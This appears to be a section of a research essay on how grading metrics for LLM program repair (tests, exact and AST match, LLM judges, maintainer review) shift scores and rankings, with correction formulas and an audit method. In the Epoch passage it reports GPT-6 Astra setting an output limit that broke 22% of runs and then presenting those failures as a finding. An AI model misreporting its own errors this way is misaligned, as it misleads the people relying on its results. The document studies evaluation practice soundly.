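An LLM judge's leniency also depends on its instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students' code from two university exams, one in computer vision and one in machine learning. The students were writing programs to answer exam questions, not repairing bugs. Two people graded each exam paper independently, and the study treats the average of their marks as correct.

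Each judge received the question, a rubric, a reference solution and the student's code. The prompts differed only in a short preamble. The neutral preamble described a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict one described a harsh assistant and included an instruction to give flawed work the lowest defensible score. It also included the rule "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

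For GPT-5.4, the average distance from the human mark was:

| Grader | Computer vision exam (35 points) | Machine learning exam (about 65 points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, neutral | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 6.90 | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.4, lenient | 2.69 | 8.30 |
| One human grader compared with the other | 2.61 | 5.13 |

With the neutral preamble, GPT-5.4 marked the computer vision exam 4.45 points too low on average, and the lenient preamble corrected most of that error. On the machine learning exam, the lenient preamble made its marks 7.94 points too high. Choosing the preamble that worked best on the first exam would have nearly doubled the error on the second.

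(The human figures are a slightly unfair standard. Averaging two people's marks cancels some of their individual errors, which makes it easier for a model to get close to the average than for one person to get close to another.)

The strict preamble affected smaller open models far more strongly. On the computer vision exam, it raised the average error of 14 of the 17 models to at least 8 points out of 35. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave every student a score at or near zero.

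The harsh tone had little effect. In a follow-up with three models, calling the assistant harsh changed the average error by less than 2 points, while adding the two sentences about withholding marks raised it to more than 20. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models stop grading. It also contradicts a rubric that awards marks for each part of a task. Adding this preamble to the OCaml scale would create the same conflict, because that scale gives 2 points for a repair that fails.

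Some models responded to the contradiction by giving partial credit in the written explanation but not in the score. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two of the strict runs and found this in 20% and 43% of the papers marked zero. A researcher would conclude either that the grading was sensible or that the students had failed, depending on whether they read only the explanations or only the scores.

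The best judge in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average error of 1.64 on the computer vision exam with the neutral preamble, compared with 2.61 between two people. So a model can grade student code about as well as a person, but the prompt needs checking against human marks on each new set of tasks. Fine-tuning is another option. After five small open models were trained on about 3,900 human-graded examples, their average errors changed by at most 0.32 points under the harsh preambles.

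Giving a model the reference solution also affects how leniently it grades. When the researchers removed the solution from the prompt of Gemini's cheapest model on the computer vision exam, its marks went from 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high, presumably because it overlooked more mistakes without a correct solution to compare against. On the same exam, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked 7.35 points too low with the solution and graded much more accurately without it, perhaps because it had penalised students for solving the problem differently.

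### Good explanations of bad code

Chat models usually explain their answers, and a well-written explanation can make incorrect code look right. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, which found that more than half of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow were incorrect. Readers still preferred ChatGPT's answers more than 35% of the time because they were comprehensive and well written, and overlooked the false information in them.

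Answer C is a small example of this problem. Its paragraph identifies the bug and quotes the correct line, so a hurried reader may not check the code below, which still has `i <= N`.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that language models preferred their own output to better work by people. If this also holds for patches, a model used as a judge will overrate the patches it wrote itself. Using a judge from another developer is an obvious precaution, though models trained on similar text may still share some preferences.

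A grader can remove the explanation before judging. Shi and colleagues gave their judge only the bug report, the rubric and the changed lines, so the repair model's explanation could not affect the verdict. Removing the explanation would expose answer C, but it would also discard the correct line in answer A, which appears only in prose. A researcher who needs to judge whole answers can still measure the explanation's effect by having each answer judged with and without it and counting how many verdicts change.

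### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

The practical standard for a patch to a working project is whether the people responsible for the code would merge it (add it to the main version). METR has twice compared test results with this standard.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks, both repairs and new features, from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its answers and found that none could be merged as it stood. Of the four that had passed the tests, only one had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average. The original developers had taken an average of about 1.3 hours per task.

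The first study had only four passing answers, and its reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. For the second study, METR hired four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches. Five models had written the patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified; 265 patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, without being told whether a person or a model had written each patch. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers approved only about 68%. METR divided the models' scores by this figure to adjust for reviewers' inconsistency. If the maintainers approved a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%.

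After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower on average than under the tests. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points, which implies that maintainers approved a little under 40% of the patches that had passed. According to METR, roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment.

The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the 68% could easily be off by 13 points either way. Using 55% or 81% instead would put the gap at about 18 or 30 points, which is still large. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points under a looser standard, in which METR counted every passing patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

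Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. So a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests accepted a bad fix. A patch with only style faults may be a perfectly good repair. Counting such patches as failures makes sense for measuring how much work a maintainer would save, but it is too strict for measuring whether the bug is gone.

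The tests also did not show how the models differed in code quality. Claude Opus 4 passed 60 of the 95 tasks, GPT-5 passed 61, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of either model.

Unlike in normal reviews, the maintainers couldn't use their projects' automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

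The maintainers found valid fixes for only one of the 27 issues covered by the 31 patches that had failed the tests. This rate of false rejection is much lower than one might expect from the audits of SWE-bench Verified. The results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that its model kept failing, while METR's sample was small and came from only three projects.

### Hand grading outside bug repair

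Hand grading can also separate models that look equal on benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on it. When Hong graded the two models' work by hand on tasks from Epoch's staff, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. These tasks were not bug repair. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an earlier round of 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments.

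The score is the share of rubric items that a model's work meets. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that a score of 65% still means the task failed, since a person would have to find and correct the remaining faults. They also describe a fault that is hard to catch without a reader. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

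## How the metric changes scores, gaps and rankings

Every grader described so far rejects some correct fixes or accepts some wrong ones. Let p be a model's true repair rate, s the share of its correct fixes that the grader accepts, and c the share of its wrong fixes that the grader rejects. The measured score is then

m = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p),

where s·p counts correct fixes that pass and (1 − c)(1 − p) counts wrong fixes that slip through.

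Suppose two models each repair 50 of 100 bugs, and the grader is a strict substring match that never accepts a wrong fix, so c = 1. One model writes its fixes much as the developers do, and the grader accepts 90% of its correct fixes. The other often writes equivalents such as `i <= N - 1`, and the grader accepts only 60%. The models score 45% and 30%, although they repaired the same number of bugs.

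If s and c are the same for both models, the formula gives

m₁ − m₂ = (s + c − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

The multiplier is at most 1, so the grader's errors shrink the gap, but they can't reverse it unless s + c is below 1. With enough bugs, even a fairly inaccurate grader will rank models correctly. But the ranking can be wrong when s or c differs between models.

### Correcting a score

Collecting the terms in p gives m = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c), and solving for p gives

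p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

For the two models above, 0.45/0.9 and 0.30/0.6 both equal 50%. Shi and colleagues tested an LLM judge with corrected rubrics, and it accepted 93% of valid patches and rejected 69% of invalid ones. If that judge passed 50% of one model's patches and 70% of another's, with the same error rates for both, the true rates of valid patches would be about 31% and 63%, a gap of 32 points instead of 20.

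In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to language models that grade answers. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chat answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar ability.

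The correction fails when s + c = 1, because the grader then accepts correct and wrong fixes equally often and its score contains no information about p. When s + c is just above 1, the correction magnifies small errors. If s + c is 1.1, a one-point error in the measured score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. The corrected rate can also be negative. A model that scores 8% with a grader that has s = 0.8 and c = 0.9 gets a corrected rate of −3%, so either the score was low by chance or the error rates were wrong.

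Estimating s and c also requires hand labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7, about 200 labels bring the interval under 10 points. That case is favourable because the corrected score is zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. For a model that really repairs half of the bugs, 200 labels split evenly between correct and wrong answers would leave a margin of about 9 points either way, even with unlimited grader verdicts.

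Using those 200 labels to measure the repair rate without an automatic grader would give a margin of about 7 points. Their formula implies that when s and c are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the correction can beat hand grading alone. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

### Borrowed error rates

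Measuring s and c once and using them for every model can make the estimated gap between two models less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve code repair. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, and 33 points lower after both models' scores were corrected with shared error rates.

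The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with s + c − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Checking for such a difference helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the difference in the judge's accuracy could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

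Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which needs labelled answers from each model. It starts with the share of correct answers in the labelled sample, then adds

λ × (grader's score on all answers − grader's score on the labelled answers).

Suppose that readers find 50% of a sample correct, and the grader accepts 56% of that sample but 52% of all the model's answers. The sample was probably a little easier than average, so with λ = 0.5 the method subtracts half of the 4-point difference, and the estimate drops to 48%. The method chooses λ to reduce the uncertainty. If the grader is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate is close to the hand count. In biology, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

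### The same patches under four metrics

*RepairLLaMA* shows how much s can vary in program repair. It grades every system's patches with tests, exact match, AST match and semantic match. The table gives the number of Defects4J bugs, out of 488, for which at least one of ten patches qualified under each metric. "Full" means full fine-tuning, and "adapter" means a LoRA adapter. The last two columns divide the exact and AST matches by the semantic matches, which gives s for each text comparison. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

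| System | Tests | Exact match | AST match | Semantic match | s for exact match | s for AST match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 23 | 33 | 45 | 51% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 47 | 60 | 72 | 65% | 83% |
| CodeLlama 7B, untuned | 131 | 52 | 70 | 83 | 63% | 84% |
| CodeLlama 7B, full | 146 | 66 | 84 | 98 | 67% | 86% |
| CodeLlama 7B, adapter | 195 | 124 | 125 | 144 | 86% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, untuned | 147 | 84 | 88 | 104 | 81% | 85% |
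| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, full | 185 | 116 | 123 | 138 | 84% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, adapter | 181 | 110 | 113 | 128 | 86% | 88% |

The eight systems ranked in the same order under all four metrics, so the metric that takes the least work to run would have been enough to identify the best system.

The size of the improvements depends on the metric. The adapter multiplies CodeLlama's score by 1.5 under the tests, 2.4 under exact match, 1.8 under AST match and 1.7 under semantic match. Exact match exaggerates the benefit because it accepts only 63% of the untuned model's correct fixes but 86% of the tuned model's. It also exaggerates the difference between the two untuned models. DeepSeek-Coder has 62% more exact matches than CodeLlama but only 25% more semantic matches. The adapter's absolute gain varies less, from 55 to 72 bugs, so a claim about percentage points would have depended less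 on the metric than a claim about ratios.

AST match does surprisingly well. Its s stays between 83% and 89% for every system except GPT-3.5, so it undercounts nearly all of them by a similar proportion.

These figures also show that correcting one model's score with another model's s can overestimate how many bugs it fixed. The study counts every exact match as correct, so exact match makes no false acceptances and the corrected score is m/s. Dividing the adapter's 124 exact matches by the untuned CodeLlama's s of 63% gives about 198 correctly fixed bugs. The readers found 144, and only 195 passed the tests.

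The tests, by contrast, are too lenient. The untuned CodeLlama produced patches that passed the tests for 131 bugs, but readers rejected those patches for 48 of them (37%). For the adapter, they rejected the patches for 51 of 195 bugs (26%). The tests therefore inflate the untuned model's score by a larger proportion, which is why they show the smallest relative gain from tuning.

Two researchers independently read only the patches that had passed the tests and didn't already match the reference, and a third settled their disagreements. The study therefore can't show how many correct fixes the tests rejected, or whether they rejected more from one model than from another. This makes the rate of semantic matches closer to a lower bound on the true repair rate.

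### When the order changes

The order is less stable on HumanEval-Java, a set of 162 small programs with inserted bugs.

| System | Tests | Exact match | AST match | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 107 | 50 | 63 | 97 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 64 | 74 | 116 |
| CodeLlama 7B, untuned | 107 | 71 | 81 | 103 |
| CodeLlama 7B, full | 109 | 74 | 83 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 7B, adapter | 118 | 75 | 82 | 109 |
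| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, untuned | 113 | 68 | 83 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, full | 129 | 96 | 101 | 119 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, adapter | 134 | 99 | 107 | 124 |

GPT-4 ranks third of the eight under the tests and the readers, but seventh under both text comparisons. Exact match accepts only 55% of GPT-4's correct fixes, compared with 69% for the CodeLlama adapter and 80% for the DeepSeek-Coder adapter.

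Full fine-tuning also seems to help CodeLlama under exact match (74 to 71) and harm it under semantic match (100 to 103). That reversal may well be noise. McNemar's test, which *RepairLLaMA* uses for its own comparisons, counts only bugs that one system fixed and the other didn't. If the systems are equally good, each such bug is equally likely to favour either one. A three-bug lead is most convincing when there are only three such bugs, but even then all three would favour the same system a quarter of the time by chance. So a three-bug lead can't reach the usual 5% threshold, and neither can a lead of four or five.

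A leaderboard from the following year shows a larger disagreement between metrics. Silva and Monperrus (2024), in *RepairBench*, tested what were then frontier models on 484 bugs from Defects4J and 90 from GitBug-Java, a set of bugs from 2023. Each model saw the faulty function and its failing tests, and the grader took the first code block from the answer. These were the standings on 30 September 2024, averaged over ten attempts per bug:

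| Model | Passes tests | AST match | AST matches per 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 11.7% | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 8.3% | 26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.2% | 12.5% | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.0% | 7.6% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 25.1% | 6.5% | 26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2% | 6.6% | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 23.0% | 6.6% | 29 |

Claude leads Gemini by almost 11 points on tests but trails it by 0.8 points on AST match. The deficit is about five bugs and could be luck, but the 11-point lead has still disappeared. Claude may have written more correct fixes that differed from the developer's, or more wrong fixes that passed the tests, or Gemini may have remembered more of the developers' fixes. Someone would have to read the patches to find out. Silva and Monperrus rank the models by the tests.

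### Why graders treat models differently

Fine-tuning can teach a model the layout needed to pass a text comparison. In *RepairLLaMA*, fine-tuning CodeLlama with the input and output format unchanged raised the share of correct fixes that passed exact match from 63% to 81%, while the share that passed AST match stayed at 84%. Tuning also raised the number of correctly fixed bugs from 83 to 102.

A similar difference in style could explain HLSDebugger's 5.5-point lead over GPT-4 when both models knew the bug's location.

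Text around the code can also change the result of a comparison. It reversed the apparent effect of full fine-tuning in the Code2LoRA experiments and hid Codestral's lead over Dolphin-Mixtral in code translation.

Tests don't remove such differences, because the code must still fit back into the program. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, gave 13 models faulty functions in four languages. Most of the models made many indentation errors in Python, where a misplaced space can stop a program from running, but the Gemini models made far fewer. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads GPT-4o by 2.5 points on the Java bugs and by 8.6 on the Python bugs. Part of the larger lead in Python may come from better repair, since the bugs are different. Campos and colleagues recommend adding a formatting step before the tests, and regrading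 the same patches after that step would show how much of the lead came from indentation.

The answer format can also change gaps and rankings. On human-written bugs in the benchmark by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 leads o4-mini by 67.7% to 66.1% when both return complete programs, and by 62.2% to 55.1% when both return diffs. On bugs in programs written by gpt-oss-20b, o4-mini ranks second of three models with complete programs but third with diffs. The models wrote new answers for each format, so these changes aren't purely due to grading. Still, a reader can't tell from the diff scores alone whether a model is worse at repairing bugs or at formatting diffs.

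#### Memorised fixes

A model's training data may include a benchmark's bugs and fixes. If the model repeats a developer's fix word for word, even exact match accepts it. Memorisation can therefore raise both the measured repair rate and s for exact match.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation by rewriting the faulty code without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing variable names with synonyms or changing how a loop was written. A model that understands the bug should still fix it, but one that recalls the original text may not recognise the new version. Each of seven models tried both versions of every bug ten times, and a patch counted as a success if it passed the tests. On Defects4J, success rates fell by 4.1% (GPT-4o) to 15.98% (Llama 3.1). The effects were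 smaller on the newer GitBug-Java.

The drops also correlated with how familiar the original code was to the model. De Koning and colleagues measured familiarity with negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. Low values mean that the text is predictable to the model.

This is suggestive, but code can also be predictable to a model because it is simple and conventional, and rewriting may make that code harder to follow. The evidence on Llama 3.1 conflicts. It had the largest fall, but *Are Large Language Models Memorizing* (2024) found only limited signs that it had memorised bug benchmarks, and much stronger signs for an older model, codegen-multi. De Koning and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which may just be worse at handling unfamiliar code.

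The results in *RepairLLaMA* don't suggest that memorised fixes produce most exact matches. If they did, the share of correct fixes that match exactly should be higher on Defects4J than on bugs from after a model's training. Across the two GPT models and the three versions of CodeLlama, the share is 71% on Defects4J and 75% on GitBug-Java, whose bugs are newer than those models' training data. The GitBug-Java figure covers only 63 fixes, many of them for the same bugs, so a moderate effect is still possible. In RepairBench, all seven models also have more AST matches per passing patch on GitBug-Java than on Defects4J, though some of those models may have been trained on the 2023 bugs in GitBug-Java too.

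An exact match is weak evidence of memorisation, because there are few ways to write `i < N` and a model can arrive at the developer's version without having seen it. Memorisation can also occur without an exact match. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compared a version of Olmo-3-32B trained on certain code with a version that wasn't, and found that the trained version had learned program logic that text comparison didn't detect. Something similar could apply to GPT-4 on HumanEval-Java, which adapts a well-known set of programming problems. *RepairLLaMA* suggests that GPT-4's good result there may reflect overfitting to those problems, but if so, the overfitting rarely involved copying the reference text.

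A memorised patch also passes tests, so the only ways to address memorisation are to use new bugs or to rewrite old ones, as De Koning and colleagues did.

### Auditing a metric on a labelled sample

Anyone with the raw answers can measure s and c for their own grader. A basic audit has five steps:

1. Write down the claim that the scores are meant to support, such as "model A repairs more bugs than model B".
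2. For each model, draw a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted and another of those it rejected. If the grader runs tests, the rejected sample must include patches that failed them.
3. Have readers label the answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the grader decided.
4. Estimate the repair rate, s and c separately for each model.
5. Compare the models on the same bugs with a paired test.

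For step 4, let v be the share of accepted answers that readers judge correct, and w the share of rejected answers that they judge correct. Then

p = m·v + (1 − m)·w, s = m·v / p, c = (1 − m)(1 − w) / (1 − p).

Suppose again that model A scores 45% and model B 30%, and that readers label 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from each. For A, they judge 96 of the accepted answers and 10 of the rejected ones correct. For B, the corresponding counts are 98 and 28. Both models then have an estimated repair rate of 49%, and the whole 15-point gap comes from s, which is 89% for A and 60% for B.

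The margins of error are about 4 points for A, 6 for B and 7 for the difference between them. So these 400 labels are enough to show that the 15-point gap is misleading, but not that the models are exactly equal. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected answers, especially B's, so labeling more of those would help most.

The number of labels needed depends on how large a difference in s would matter. An audit needs about 50 correct fixes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between CodeLlama's 63% and 86%. It needs about 200 from each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90%. Readers have to label more answers than this, because only the correct fixes count.

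For the paired comparison in step 5, the readers label both models' answers to the same random bugs. If A alone fixes 20 bugs and B alone fixes 10, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so A's lead could easily be chance. If A alone fixes 10 and B fixes none that A misses, the lead is still 10 bugs, but the p-value is 0.002. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the totals, which is a good reason to publish results bug by bug.

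McNemar's test requires a yes-or-no result for each bug. When each model makes several attempts per bug, researchers can compare two models' pass rates with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, as Campos and colleagues do with 15 attempts. This test takes the difference between the two pass rates on each bug and ranks those differences by size.

A third kind of test can show whether changing the metric really changes the gap. The researcher draws bugs at random with replacement, keeping both models' answers and all the verdicts attached to each bug, and recalculates the gap under both metrics. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between the two gaps gives a plausible range for how far they differ. Fiedler also keeps the models' answers paired when resampling. He recommends publishing s and c for each model with confidence intervals, stating whether the scores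 are raw or corrected, and weakening the claim if the grader is poor.

An audit often reveals an obvious improvement, such as a normalisation rule that would let the grader accept a dozen correct fixes that it had rejected. After the change, the researcher should measure s and c on newly labelled answers, because the old sample will make the repaired grader look better than it is.
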